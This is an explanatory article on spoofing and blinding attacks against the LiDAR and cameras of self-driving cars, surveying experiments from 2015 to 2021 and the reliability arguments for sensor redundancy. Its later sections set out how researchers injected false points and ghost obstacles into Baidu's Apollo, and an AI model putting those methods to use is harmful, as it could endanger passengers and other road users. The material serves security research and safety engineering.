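# Attacks on the LiDAR and cameras of self-driving cars, and what they show about trusting sensors

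## How LiDAR and cameras tell a car what is on the road

Self-driving cars detect what is on the road mainly with cameras, radar and LiDAR, which measures distance by timing the return of its own laser pulses. Software turns the sensors' output into a list of objects, and the car's driving is based on that list. Since 2015, security researchers have shown that they can add nonexistent objects to the list, or remove real ones, by aiming light at the sensors or placing images and objects in their view. These attacks do not require breaking into the car's computers. The experiments are also relevant to the wider engineering question of how far a machine can rely on its sensors, and whether adding a sensor of a different kind protects against the failure of the first. People who rely on a second sensor usually assume that the two fail independently.

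The importance of the object list depends on the car. SAE International, an engineering body, grades automation from level 0 (none) to level 5 (no human needed in any conditions). Driver assistance is level 2, where the car steers and keeps its distance while a human driver watches the road and corrects it. One example is version 2.5 of Apollo, an open-source driving system from the Chinese technology company Baidu. According to Apollo's *Perception* (2018), it used a single forward camera and a radar to keep the car in its lane and behind the vehicle in front.

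A driverless car has nobody at the wheel to overrule it. Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, carried passengers without a driver in 14 cities by September 2026, according to Compton (2026) in *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*. Waymo (2024) listed 13 cameras, 4 LiDARs and 6 radars with overlapping fields of view for its sixth-generation system. Tesla uses no LiDAR and relies on 8 to 11 exterior cameras, according to Gupta and Passerone (2026) in *Robust Vision Systems for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles*. A false laser echo could therefore affect a Waymo car but not a Tesla, while an image that misleads a camera could affect either.

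### Distance from an echo

A LiDAR fires a short pulse of infrared laser light and waits for the reflection. Light travels at a known speed, so the delay gives the distance. Shin, Kim and colleagues, in *Illusion and Dazzle*, an early study of attacks on LiDAR, write the relation as

distance = speed of light × elapsed time / 2

The formula divides by two because the pulse travels out and back. Suppose an echo arrives after 200 nanoseconds. Light travels 300 million metres per second, so the pulse has covered 60 metres and the object is 30 metres away. The elapsed time is the only quantity in the formula that the sensor measures, and each nanosecond adds 15 centimetres to the calculated distance.

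The LiDAR also records the direction of each pulse, which together with the distance gives the 3D position of one point. A scan across the whole field of view produces a set of these positions, called a point cloud. Most LiDARs sold for cars are pulsed. Guo (2025), in *Ranging Performance Analysis in Automotive DToF Lidars*, also describes a type that emits a continuous beam whose frequency changes steadily and compares the returning light with a reference. Background light and ordinary interference from other devices can affect a pulsed sensor but, according to Guo, not this second type.

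The echo is very faint, and its power falls with the square of the distance (Li and Ibanez-Guzman, 2020, *Lidar for Autonomous Driving*), so an object ten times as far away returns a hundredth of the light. Eye-safety rules stop manufacturers from compensating with a stronger laser, so the receiver has to pick out a weak signal in full sunlight. In the common design that Guo analyses, the electronics log an arrival when the voltage from the light detector crosses a threshold. Guo sets this threshold at five times the usual size of the fluctuations from background light, which keeps the chance of a false trigger below three in ten million for each comparison. The calculation treats stray light as random noise and does not account for pulses that somebody sends on purpose.

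### Direction without distance

A camera collects light that is already in the scene. Each pixel records light from one direction, and the object it came from may be at any distance in that direction. In a single image, a car 1.8 metres wide and 20 metres away looks as wide as an object 3.6 metres wide and 40 metres away. The ratio of width to distance is 0.09 in both cases, so each fills a little over five degrees of the view.

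Hallyburton, Liu and colleagues (2021) explain in *Security Analysis of Camera-LiDAR Fusion Against Black-Box Attacks on Autonomous Vehicles* that when software draws a box around a car in an image, the box corresponds to a frustum, a pyramid with its top cut off that widens away from the camera. The real car could be at any depth inside it. Software can still estimate depth by comparing two cameras' views, following how the picture changes as the camera moves, or using the typical size of a car and the place where its tyres meet the road. These estimates are inferences, and they hold only when the scene is the kind the software's designers expected.

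Cameras compensate for LiDAR's weakness in recognising objects. They capture colour, texture and writing, and a neural network can tell a cyclist from a signpost far more easily in an image than in a sparse set of points. Li and Ibanez-Guzman say cars carry both sensors because the camera is poor at measuring distance and the LiDAR is poor at recognising what it has measured. However, the camera's poor distance measurement also makes it a weak check on the LiDAR when the LiDAR's range is wrong.

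### From a parked car to the brakes

This section uses Baidu's Apollo software to show how a self-driving car detects a car parked 30 metres ahead in its lane. Apollo covers the whole driving task, from perception and positioning to prediction, planning and control, and comes with a simulator. It has more than 100 partners, according to Baidu's *Welcome to Apollo*. Many of the attack experiments used Apollo mainly because anyone can read and run its code, unlike commercial robotaxi software.

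*Adversarial Sensor Attack on LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving* (Cao, Zhou and colleagues, 2019) describes how a self-driving car processes LiDAR data. Echoes from the back of the parked car become a patch of points, each with three coordinates and a brightness. A filter compares the points with a detailed map and drops those that lie off the road. The software then divides the surroundings into a grid of 512 by 512 cells and summarises the points in each cell with a few numbers, such as how many there are and how high the tallest one stands. A neural network uses these numbers to estimate the probability that each cell belongs to an obstacle. A later step groups the likely cells, discards weak groups and draws a box around each remaining group. Together, these steps make up the detector, the software that turns points or pixels into a list of objects. The tracker then links boxes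 from successive scans into one continuing object and works out its speed, which is zero for the parked car.

Meanwhile, the camera's detector has drawn a rectangle around an object in the image and given it a label, "car", and a confidence score. Sensor fusion combines the LiDAR and camera evidence into one picture of the scene. Prediction software estimates where each object will go next, the planner chooses a path and a speed, and the control software sends the command to brake. *End-to-End Learning vs. Modular Architectures* (2026) puts the time limit for this whole process at under 90 milliseconds for a car driving through a city at 40 km/h, which covers one metre in that time.

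Some newer systems do not have these separate stages. *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (2026) contrasts the classical pipeline with designs in which engineers train perception, prediction and planning together, so that information flows across the old boundaries between stages. Most research on attacks concerns the classical pipeline. Its intermediate lists make it easier to debug and to see where an attack first had an effect.

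### Three ways to combine a camera with a LiDAR

Hallyburton and colleagues sort fusion by what the system combines.

In feature-level fusion, a network takes in numerical features computed from the camera image and the LiDAR points, and produces a single list of objects. It doesn't produce separate camera and LiDAR detections that an engineer could compare. Some designs merge the raw data before computing any features.

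Cascaded fusion uses one sensor's detections to guide the processing of the other's data. Typically, the camera's detector finds a car in the image, and a second network examines only the LiDAR points in the matching frustum, the region of space visible through that part of the image, to get the depth. If the camera's detector misses the car, the second network has no region to search.

Apollo belongs to the last family, in which each sensor has its own detector and the system matches the finished detections. *SoK* (Khan, Islam and Hasan, 2026), a survey of 48 studies of attacks on car perception, describes a common matching rule. The software projects the LiDAR's 3D box into the camera image, then divides the area it shares with the camera's box by the total area the two boxes cover. If the result is above a set value, the software treats the two boxes as one object. The rule compares the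 boxes within the image, so it does not use distance directly.

Gupta and Passerone see a trade-off between combining sensor data early and combining it late. If a system merges the data before checking each stream separately, a disturbance in one stream can spread into the shared representation. Finished detections are easier to cross-check, but analyzing the raw data together might have revealed objects that neither detector finds alone. Late comparison also requires a rule for when the sensors disagree. A car that brakes whenever either sensor reports an obstacle will rarely miss one but will sometimes stop for nothing. Waiting for both to agree reduces unnecessary stops, but the car then will not brake for a pedestrian whom only one sensor detects.

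### Where an error can enter

Suppose the road ahead is empty but the LiDAR records a handful of points 10 metres away. These points are a false measurement, because no surface at those positions reflected the laser. If the detector then identifies the points as a vehicle, that is a false detection, and if the planner brakes for it, that is a wrong driving decision. An error at one stage doesn't always cause an error at the next, and the detector or planner can also make an error when its input is correct.

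Cao and colleagues reproduced an earlier method of injecting points and tried several patterns on Apollo's detector, but it detected no obstacle until they tailored the points to its neural network. Detectors can also misinterpret real objects when nothing interferes with the laser. Gupta and Passerone describe an experiment in which detectors took 3D-printed polyhedrons for vehicles.

Detection software can make two basic kinds of error. In a false positive, it reports an object that is not there, called a ghost object. In a false negative, it misses an object that is there, and an attack meant to cause this is called a removal attack. Hallyburton and colleagues add a case in which the software reports a real car at the wrong distance or in the wrong lane, which amounts to a false negative at the car's true position and a false positive at the reported one. A ghost object can cause an emergency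 stop or a sudden lane change, which risks a collision from behind, while a missed object can let the car drive into a vehicle or a person.

Whether either harm follows depends on the later stages of the system. Khan and colleagues point out that each module relies on the correctness of the output before it, so the planner will brake for a ghost as it would for a real truck. But Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, traced sensor errors through 121 papers and warn that success against one component "does not guarantee system-level harm". The tracker may drop an object that appears in only one scan, and fusion may discard it if other sensors don't detect it. A ghost beside the road may not change the planned path. Tracking and prediction can also make things worse, by carrying an intermittent error across the gaps or projecting a wrong position into the future. Because an attack that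 fools a detector nine times in ten may cause accidents less often than that, a paper's success rate means little unless the reader knows which component it measures.

### False light and broken-into computers

An intruder who controls a car's computers could edit the object list directly. Engineers know how to defend against this, using methods such as encryption, access control and signed software, though they do not always apply them well. In a spoofing attack, the attacker instead sends the sensor a false physical signal that it records as a real measurement. For a LiDAR, that signal is light. Cao and colleagues note that this takes no contact with the sensor and no interference with its digital data. Encrypting the data sent from the LiDAR to the computer would not help, because it would already contain the false distance.

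Shin and colleagues distinguish this route from two others. In one, the attacker disturbs a sensor with a physical quantity it is not meant to measure, as when sound upsets a gyroscope. In the other, the attacker induces false signals in the wire behind the sensor. *Anywhere, Any-Stymie* (2026) studies a hybrid that is harder to classify, in which a light signal activates malicious software hidden inside a LiDAR. The light is only the trigger, and someone must have compromised the device beforehand, so the attack is closer to a break-in than to spoofing.

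Blinding is a cruder attack than spoofing, though it uses the same channel. A sensor's output follows its input only up to a limit, above which the sensor saturates. A strong enough light saturates the LiDAR's receiver, so it no longer registers real echoes from that direction. Shin and colleagues judge that a system could easily notice blinding but not prevent it, and they found no function in the LiDAR they tested that raised an alarm. Spoofing is much harder to detect from the sensor's data alone, because it leaves the sensor in its normal working range and the output looks like any other scan.

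A LiDAR can work perfectly and still report something false. It can detect a pulse, time its arrival correctly and apply the right formula, but the result is the distance to an object only if the pulse is the sensor's own light, reflected straight back from a surface. Simply detecting that a signal has crossed a threshold doesn't establish this. Shin and colleagues call this the "semantic gap" between a circumstance and how a sensor perceives it. They give the example of a seismometer, whose needle moves in an earthquake but can also move when a child shakes the instrument. A self-test would find no fault in either case.

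They do not count setting off a smoke detector with real smoke as spoofing, because the smoke is there. A picture of a pedestrian projected onto the road is a borderline case under this definition, because the camera accurately records real light and the error begins only when the detector labels a flat image as a person.

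## What it means for sensors to fail independently

A LiDAR can pass every self-test and still report an object that is not there, so engineers need another source to check its readings. They usually add a second sensor of a different kind. The amount of protection this gives depends on three assumptions, which people often treat as one when they call the sensors independent.

### Three separate assumptions

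*Independent faults* is the assumption that one sensor's chance of error does not depend on whether another is in error. If A is the event that the camera is wrong and B the event that the LiDAR is wrong, it means that

P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B)

If a car's LiDAR and camera fail independently, learning that the LiDAR is wrong does not change the probability that the camera is wrong. Independence depends on the conditions, so sensors that err independently in clear weather may err together in fog.

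*No simultaneous attack* is the assumption that an attacker cannot mislead all the sensors at once. Cao, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Invisible for both Camera and LiDAR*, state it as the premise that "not all fusion sources are (or can be) attacked at the same time". This wording includes both the claim that attackers do not attack all the sources at once and the stronger claim that they cannot. A security argument requires the stronger claim, because attackers' habits may change.

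*Recoverability* is the assumption that one correct sensor is enough for the combined system to find the truth. Cao and colleagues describe the common belief that if one sensor escapes an attack, some fusion algorithm could use it to detect or prevent the attack. The assumption does not apply when every sensor is wrong.

Each of these can hold while another fails. Suppose a car with one camera and one LiDAR must decide whether its lane is blocked, and either sensor may miss an obstacle but neither ever reports a ghost object. If the car brakes whenever either sensor reports something, it will be right whenever at least one sensor is right, so recoverability holds. The first two rows below describe such a car, and in the last row the sensors can also report ghosts.

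| Situation | Independent faults | No simultaneous attack | Recoverability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary errors are unrelated, but an attacker can put an object on the road that both sensors miss | Holds in ordinary driving | Fails | Holds |
| Fog makes both sensors miss obstacles, and attackers have only a laser that affects the LiDAR | Fails | Holds | Holds |
| Ordinary errors are unrelated and no attacker can reach both sensors, but either sensor may miss an obstacle or report a ghost | Holds | Holds | Fails |

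To see why recoverability fails in the last row, suppose the LiDAR reports an obstacle 10 metres ahead and the camera reports a clear lane. The camera may have missed a real obstacle, or the LiDAR may be reporting one that isn't there. The readings are the same in both cases, so software that uses only these readings will make the same decision in both, and in one of them it will be wrong. Braking may be the safer mistake, but the car still needs more information to determine which sensor is right, such as data from a third sensor or the scans from the previous second.

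Even when an algorithm could work out what is really there from the sensor data, the car may not be using that algorithm. In a cascaded design where the camera detects objects first, for example, correct LiDAR data makes no difference once the camera has missed a pedestrian.

### The arithmetic of joint failure

The following numbers are invented for illustration. A camera and a LiDAR each fail once in 10,000 cases, where a case is one occasion on which the car must judge whether its lane is clear. If their faults are independent, they fail together in

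1/10,000 × 1/10,000 = 1/100,000,000

of cases, or once in 100 million.

Now add an attack that misleads both sensors together once in a million cases. At all other times they fail independently, exactly as before. The joint failure rate is the sum of the two contributions:

1/1,000,000 + 1/100,000,000 = 1.01 in a million

Joint failures have become about a hundred times more common, and the attack accounts for 99% of them. Testing each sensor on its own would hardly reveal the change, because each sensor's error rate has risen only from 100 to 101 per million. Engineers who test the sensors together would find that the LiDAR is now wrong in about one of every 100 cases in which the camera is wrong, up from one in every 10,000 before the attack.

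Making both sensors ten times as reliable would not solve this. The chance of both failing independently would shrink to one in 10 billion, but the total chance of both failing would stay at about one in a million.

A fault rate measured over one year of driving is a fair guide to the next if the car and the roads stay the same, but an attack rate can change because it depends on what people decide to do. An average of one attack per million cases may be reasonable over all driving but useless at a junction where somebody has set up equipment, since every passing car may be attacked.

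### Common causes

The case for redundancy comes from hardware. According to *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability*, redundancy works there because parts wear out independently, and the same conclusion does not immediately follow for design faults in software. Two copies of a program contain the same mistakes and fail on the same inputs. Software engineers therefore proposed N-version programming, in which separate teams each write their own version of a program and a voter selects the majority answer. They assumed that programs written independently would fail independently.

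*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Students at two universities wrote 27 programs from one specification. Each program read simulated radar reflections and decided whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. Each had to pass 200 tests to enter the experiment. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on a million random inputs and checked the answers against a trusted reference program.

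Six of the 27 programs never failed, and 23 were right more than 99.9% of the time. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, and eight failed together on two inputs. If the programs had failed independently, each at the same rate as before, there would have been only about 126 joint failures.

Some of the shared mistakes were subtle. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which gives wrong results in borderline cases because computers round numbers. More than one programmer, when checking whether three points lay on a straight line, tested for an angle of zero but forgot 180 degrees. Programs from both universities shared faults, so similar teaching is not an obvious explanation. Knight and Leveson suggest that some parts of a problem may be harder than others, and that people working separately make mistakes in the same places. The same could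 be true of detectors, since an overturned lorry may be hard to recognise both in an image and in a point cloud.

The experiment covered one small program, and Knight and Leveson concluded only that N-version programming may be less reliable than independence predicts, not that it fails. Supporters of the method disputed the work, and Knight and Leveson accused them, in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, of misstating what the experiment had done. Butler and Finelli raise a more general problem that holds whoever was right. In *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, they argue that no experiment can establish independence at the very low failure rates needed when lives are at stake, and that the informal arguments for independence are too weak for engineers to assume it without proof.

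Hardware has shared failures too. Knight and Leveson mention an aircraft that crashed after a single vibration affected all three parts of a triply redundant system. Reliability engineers call an event or condition that makes several components fail together a common cause. The simplest way to include common causes in a calculation is the beta-factor model, in which a fraction β of each component's failures comes from causes that disable all the components at once. For two components that each fail with probability p, the joint failure probability is roughly βp + p² when β is small. If p is one in 10,000 and β is 1%, the joint failure probability is about one in a million, the same as with the attack above.

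A common cause can make two sensors fail together more often than chance would predict, even if it only raises their error rates. Suppose fog is present 1% of the time and raises each sensor's error rate from one in 10,000 to one in 100, and that the two sensors' errors are independent both in fog and in clear weather. Over all driving, each sensor then fails about twice in 10,000 cases. Multiplying those averages gives four joint failures in 100 million cases, but the true number is about 100, or 25 times as many, and nearly all of them happen in fog.

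### Developers' arguments for redundant sensing

Developers want sensors to fail independently partly because they can then demonstrate safety with much less driving. Mobileye, which makes driver-assistance and self-driving systems, set out the argument in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017). Its target is a one-in-a-billion chance per hour of a dangerous sensing mistake. Confirming that directly would take more than a billion hours of driving, or 3.3 million cars recording for a year. Mobileye proposed building three subsystems on different technologies and letting the majority decide whether a situation is dangerous.

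The paper does not require full independence. It calls two kinds of error approximately independent if, for some constant c,

P(both err) ≤ c × P(first errs) × P(second errs)

If each of the three subsystems misses a real danger with probability at most p, and reports a nonexistent one with probability at most p, their majority vote is wrong with probability at most 6cp². The six comes from three pairs of subsystems and two kinds of mistake. Because p is squared, each subsystem needs only about 100,000 test examples instead of a billion.

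The bound allows for some dependence. If c rises from 1 to 100, the subsystems must be ten times as reliable, which requires roughly ten times the test data, still far less than a billion hours. But c must be known to be no larger than 100, and testing the subsystems separately can't establish that, because c depends on how often they err on the same occasion.

The paper argues that c is likely to be small but does not measure it. Bad weather hampers cameras but not radar, while stray metal objects confuse radar but not cameras. Fog affects both cameras and LiDAR, but the paper predicts that the camera will miss objects and the LiDAR will report objects that aren't there, because its light reflects off droplets. A majority of the sensors would rarely make either mistake. This argument is reasonable for weather but much weaker for an attacker, who can try to cause the same kind of error in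 both sensors, as Cao and colleagues did in 2021 with an object designed so that neither would detect it.

Weast (2020) gives a simpler version of the multiplication in *Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach to Safe and Scalable Automated Vehicles*. Writing for Intel, which owned Mobileye, he considers a camera subsystem and a radar-and-LiDAR subsystem that each run 10,000 hours between safety-relevant failures. Because the two are independent, he multiplies the figures and gets 100 million hours for the pair. A fleet of 100 cars could test each subsystem to the 10,000-hour level in a few months.

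Mobileye still makes this case. According to its *True Redundancy*, each of the company's two channels builds a full model of the car's surroundings, and validating them takes tens of thousands of hours of data, where a system that fuses its sensors earlier would need hundreds of millions. Mobileye's *When it comes to AV safety experience counts* calls fusing the sensors good for comfort but bad for safety. Driving Vision News' *Mobileye CEO Presentation "Now. Next. Beyond" / Amnon Shashua @ CES 2025*, an account of a talk by Mobileye's chief executive, describes a newer arrangement called Primary, Guardian, Fallback, meant to ensure that a failure involves at least two subsystems. It also warns that braking on a signal from any one of three sensors would make unnecessary braking three times as likely.

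Keeping the channels separate removes one important common cause of failure. In Weast's example, mud on a camera lens can spoil the single picture that a fused system builds, but a separate radar-and-LiDAR channel can still drive the car. However, both channels sense the same road at the same moment, and separate software does not protect them from something on it that both find hard to detect.

*Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving* (Werling, Faller and colleagues, 2025), a more cautious treatment from BMW, describes the safety work behind the company's first level 3 system, which lets the driver look away from the road in motorway traffic jams at up to 60 km/h. In one simplified example, a car has a camera, a LiDAR and a radar, and brakes when at least two of them detect a pedestrian. Over 1,000 encounters, one sensor never misses the pedestrian, another misses once and the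 third misses twice. Allowing for the small sample, the estimated probability that fewer than two sensors detect the pedestrian is about one in 90,000. Getting the same estimate by testing the whole system would take around 100,000 successful stops, a hundred times as much data.

Werling and colleagues assume independence only "in this first analysis". They warn that ignoring dependence can make a risk estimate too optimistic or too pessimistic, and they recommend adding common causes to the model explicitly. Rain, for instance, shortens the distance at which a car detects an obstacle and lengthens the distance it needs to stop. A model that treated these effects as unrelated would underestimate the risk of a collision.

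### Measuring how errors correlate

Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021), in *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help to Test for Super-Human Automated ...*, measured how often neural networks make mistakes on the same inputs. They used small standard image datasets, such as handwritten letters, and calculated a correlation ρ, which is 0 when errors are unrelated and 1 when two networks fail on exactly the same inputs. Pairs of networks given the same images had correlations between 0.57 and 0.74. Training the networks on separate data lowered the correlation, but changing the network design or the random starting point made almost no difference.

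Giving the networks different views helped more. When five networks each looked at three-dimensional digits from a different angle, the average correlation fell to about 0.25. At least one of the five was right 97% of the time, compared with nearly 100% if they had failed independently. Gottschalk and colleagues also tried training networks to avoid each other's mistakes. When they pushed this hard enough, the correlation fell further, but the networks became less accurate.

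Even a small correlation matters a great deal. For two subsystems that each fail with a small probability p, Gottschalk and colleagues derive

P(both fail) ≈ ρp + p²

which has the same form as the beta-factor model. When p is tiny, the first term dominates unless ρ is about as small as p itself. A correlation of 0.01, which they call extremely weak and rarely found in nature, already limits the benefit of the second subsystem to a factor of 100. The invented attack above, which struck once in a million cases, gives the camera and the LiDAR a correlation of almost exactly 0.01.

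Testing can't easily show that sensors fail independently, because proving that the correlation between their failures is low enough takes about as much data as testing the complete system directly. Developers can therefore save data only if they have some other reason to believe the failures are independent.

Two views of a digit are much more alike than a photograph and a set of laser echoes, and Gottschalk and colleagues say their findings do not apply directly to cameras, LiDAR and radar. Real sensors may well have less correlated errors. But the experiment gives reason not to assume that two networks fail independently just because they receive different data.

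### Redundancy in the early attack papers

Petit, Stottelaar and colleagues (2015) were already sceptical of redundancy when they aimed light at a Mobileye camera and a LiDAR in *Remote Attacks on Automated Vehicles Sensors*. They studied the sensors themselves because they thought fusion could not fully work on raw data that is poor or fake. They mentioned extra cameras as one way to handle poor image quality, but warned that such measures take up space and processing power and add cost, which is a serious objection in the car industry.

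Shin and colleagues considered two forms of redundancy in 2017. They thought several LiDARs with overlapping views would reduce the effect of an attack, but called this "not a definitive solution" because an attacker can blind several at once. False points are also hard to detect in an area that only one LiDAR covers. They did not consider mixing sensor types an ultimate solution either, because other researchers had already blinded, jammed or spoofed radars, cameras and ultrasonic sensors.

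Separate attacks on a camera and a radar show that neither is safe alone, but deceiving both at once is harder. The attacker has to reach them at the same moment and, to create a convincing false object, make them report it in the same place. Cao and colleagues write in their 2021 paper that combining stickers to fool the camera with a laser to fool the LiDAR would raise the cost and require precise synchronisation. Earlier attacks had each targeted the camera or the LiDAR alone, and many researchers recommended sensor fusion as the defence. Cao and colleagues stated the assumption that the two sensors would not be attacked at the same time, and tested it by looking for a single object that would affect both.

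### Counting compromised sensors

Another way to reason about redundancy is to assume a limit on how many sensors may be wrong and work out what the car can still know for certain, without multiplying probabilities. The computer scientist Keith Marzullo published an influential version in 1990. Each sensor reports an interval, such as 29.5 to 30.5 metres, that contains the true value if the sensor is working correctly. If at most f of n sensors are wrong, at least n − f of the intervals contain the true value. The software finds every value that lies in at least n − f intervals and reports the smallest interval that covers them all.

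Suppose a car is 30 metres ahead. The radar puts it at 29.5 to 30.5 metres, and the camera, which is less precise about distance, puts it at 27 to 33. An attacker makes the LiDAR report 9.9 to 10.1. The software assumes that at most one of the three sensors is wrong, so it looks for distances that fall within at least two of the ranges. Only the radar and camera ranges overlap, so the answer is 29.5 to 30.5 metres and the false reading has no effect. This works whether a broken part or an attacker produced the reading, and however likely either was.

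Without the radar, the method has only two sensors to compare. If one of them may be wrong, the software has to accept any distance consistent with either reading, so its answer is a range from 9.9 to 33 metres. That range contains the true distance but is useless for deciding whether to brake. For a precise result, fewer than half of the sensors can be wrong, so with only two sensors, both must be right.

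Two channels can still detect that something is wrong, which is enough if there is a safe way to stop. Knight and Leveson describe paired programs in the flap controls of the Airbus A310, which disconnect when their outputs differ too much and leave the landing to backup procedures. In a Swedish railway system, disagreement turned the signals red, but a car on a motorway has no equally safe response.

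Radoslav Ivanov, Miroslav Pajic and Insup Lee later applied Marzullo's intervals to sensors under attack. They found that an attacker who sees the correct measurements before sending a false one can do more harm. In the example above, a false LiDAR reading of 32 to 32.2 metres would overlap the camera's interval, and the combined interval would widen to 29.5 to 32.2 metres. It would still contain the true distance, but would locate the other vehicle less precisely.

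For yes-or-no questions, such as whether there is a pedestrian in the lane, the equivalent method is a majority vote. *Reliability of fault-tolerant system architectures for automated driving systems* (2022) compares arrangements of three sensors and three controllers and finds that two-out-of-three voting in both groups is the most suitable for tolerating faults. Simpler parallel designs keep running as long as one component works, but they can't check their inputs by majority vote.

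The assumption that an attacker cannot mislead every sensor at once guarantees only that at least one sensor is unaffected. In a car with three sensors, the attacker could still mislead two, but a majority vote can tolerate only one. If a single object on the road deceives both the camera and the LiDAR, they will outvote a radar that is right.

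## Spoofed LiDAR points and ghost objects

Researchers first attacked automotive LiDARs in isolation, with no camera or radar to check them against. Of four studies published between 2015 and 2020, each later one overcame a limitation of the previous one. An attacker can use light alone to create a false point, which is a position in the point cloud where no surface reflected the laser. For a ghost object to appear, the detector must also wrongly classify such points as an object.

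### Copies of a wall

Petit and colleagues carried out the earliest of the four studies in 2015, on an ibeo LUX 3. This LiDAR scans a field 110 degrees wide with four beams, one above the other, and has a range of up to 200 metres. They had its data sheets but didn't know its inner workings. They assumed an attacker with little money, so they used ordinary components that cost less than $60, not counting the laboratory pulse generators they also needed to create the false objects.

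Petit and colleagues placed a LiDAR indoors, facing a wall one metre away. In one experiment, their equipment picked up the LiDAR's pulses and sent copies back, and the LiDAR registered echoes from 20 and 50 metres away. In another, they chose the false distance by controlling the delay before each copy. The LiDAR then registered a second wall about 50 metres away, and later several walls at once, at 40, 50 and 70 metres.

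The real wall stayed in the data. The LUX 3 can record up to three echoes of one pulse, which helps in bad weather, when some of the light may bounce off rain and the rest off a car. It recorded the real wall as the first echo and the copies as the second and third. A pulse can produce a second echo when it clips the edge of one object and carries on to another. A solid wall would have blocked the light, which makes echoes from behind it much less plausible, but the LiDAR reported the copies anyway.

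The LUX 3 also has built-in tracking software that groups points into objects, labels them and gives each one a number. It labelled the false walls "Unknown big" and sometimes "Car", so this experiment produced ghost objects as well as false points. But the software could not track them consistently. In less than half a second it gave one false wall three different numbers, as if three objects had appeared one after another. A car's planner might ignore an object that keeps vanishing, or it might brake each time it appears, but Petit and colleagues had no complete driving system to test this on. They also note that the sensor systems in cars usually clean up the data and pass on objects, while they worked with raw measurements.

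Distance was the main limit. The nearest false echo was 20 metres away, and the nearest copy of the wall was about 40 metres away. A car at high speed covers 40 metres in roughly a second, but a slower one would have time to react. Everything in the experiments was stationary, and nobody measured the maximum distance from the LiDAR at which the equipment would work. Petit and colleagues expected similar results outdoors but left testing this to later research.

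### Points nearer than the attacker

Petit and colleagues concluded from the copied echoes that the LiDAR's pulses "are not encoded", meaning that nothing in a pulse identifies the device that sent it. After firing a pulse, a LiDAR waits for as long as light would need to reach its maximum range and return. According to Shin and colleagues, it treats every pulse that arrives in this period as an echo of the last one it fired. Similarly, someone measuring the width of a valley by timing the echo of a shout could mistake another person's shout of the same word for the echo. Shin and colleagues call real echoes and attack pulses "indistinguishable", and *Neural Reconstruction of LiDAR Point Clouds under Jamming Attacks via Full-Waveform Representation* (2026) uses the same word nine years later.

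An attacker who waits for a pulse and then replies cannot make a point appear nearer than the attacking equipment. Even an immediate reply takes as long to come back as a reflection from the equipment, and any delay makes the point appear farther away. In the 2015 experiments, delays in the cables and circuits accounted for the 20 metres. Shin and colleagues point out that a car on a road would reach the attacker's vehicle before the false object, so the attacker would be the more dangerous obstacle.

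To make a false point appear closer than the spoofing equipment, an attacker has to make the false pulse arrive sooner than a reply to the LiDAR's own pulse could. Shin and colleagues did this in 2017 by predicting when the LiDAR would fire. Their target, a Velodyne VLP-16, sends 16 beams in every direction as it spins. It fired identical pulses in a regular sequence, so the equipment could detect one pulse and send light timed for a later one. With the equipment 12 metres from the sensor, false points appeared in the empty space between them.

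The attack therefore relied on the LiDAR's predictability as well as the missing identification. Shin and colleagues found no product whose specification mentioned random pulses. But *Navigating Threats* (Guesmi and Shafique, 2024) classes the VLP-16 as a first-generation LiDAR and lists several newer models that vary the timing of their pulses.

Shin and colleagues produced at most ten false points, all in one horizontal line. The receiver turns with the laser and accepts light from only a narrow range of directions at any moment, so a fixed attacker can affect only a thin slice of the scene, in this case about 2 degrees wide. They calculated that the VLP-16 needed an acceptance angle only about one four-hundredth as large, but narrowing it would make the sensor less sensitive to faint echoes.

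Shin and colleagues did not test whether a car would treat ten points as an obstacle, because the VLP-16 supplies only a point cloud and has no recognition software like that of the LUX 3. They argued that ten points could still be dangerous. At a distance of 55 metres, 2 degrees spans 1.9 metres, about the width of a car, and 55 metres is also the braking distance from 60 miles per hour. A car travelling at that speed would have to brake at once, with no time to check whether the points were real.

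The geometry is right, but the argument assumes that the car's software would report an object there. A single row of points has width but no height, and a detector trained on whole cars may well ignore it. The experiment showed only that a real laser could put false points into a real sensor's output at a chosen distance. Most of the work took place indoors, though Shin and colleagues report that the method also worked outside in sunlight.

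### From false points to a ghost vehicle

In 2019 Cao and colleagues tested the missing step by trying to make Apollo report an obstacle a few metres in front of the car, where it would affect driving most immediately. They first repeated the 2017 attack on a VLP-16 with better equipment, which raised the number of false points from ten to around 100, spread over all 16 beams. About 60 of the points stayed stable from scan to scan.

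Cao and colleagues ran their laser experiments indoors, not on a car in the street, so they recorded the false points and added them by computer to point clouds that Baidu had collected on streets in Sunnyvale, California. They then ran Apollo's own perception software on the result.

The researchers' first three trials used no knowledge of the detector. They replayed the false points from the 2017 study and from their own equipment, then placed their own points in 100 different directions around the car, and then tried 100 random shapes close in front of it. Each random shape had 160 points, more than the laser could deliver. Apollo reported no obstacles in any of these trials. A real car about 7 metres ahead covers a much wider angle than the false points did and can return up to a thousand points.

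Cao and colleagues then assumed that the attacker had complete knowledge of Apollo's neural network, since a determined attacker could reverse engineer it. They used a computer search to adjust the recorded points, within the limits measured in the laser experiments, looking for a version that the network would score as an obstacle. The first search often got stuck on a poor solution, but a second one that began from many different starting points did much better.

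The introduction to their paper gives success rates of 30% for the first search and about 75% for the second. The 75% applies only to attacks with 60 false points, the most that the equipment could produce reliably. In the results section, the average success rate over attacks of different strengths is 18.9% for the first search and 43.3% for the second. An attack succeeded if Apollo's LiDAR software reported an obstacle between 2 and 8 metres ahead in one scan. All 300 scans came from a single 30-second drive.

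Cao and colleagues also tested whether the ghosts would last beyond a single scan. They added false points that had worked in one scan to the next 15 scans, about a second and a half of driving. With 60 points, the detector kept reporting the ghost more than 75% of the time on average. They also made new laser recordings, which differed slightly from the originals because the equipment was imprecise, and adjusted them in the same way. These succeeded 90% of the time with 60 points. Both tests began with attacks that had already worked, so they measure how long a successful ghost lasts and how much imprecision it tolerates, but give little evidence of how easily an attacker could create one.

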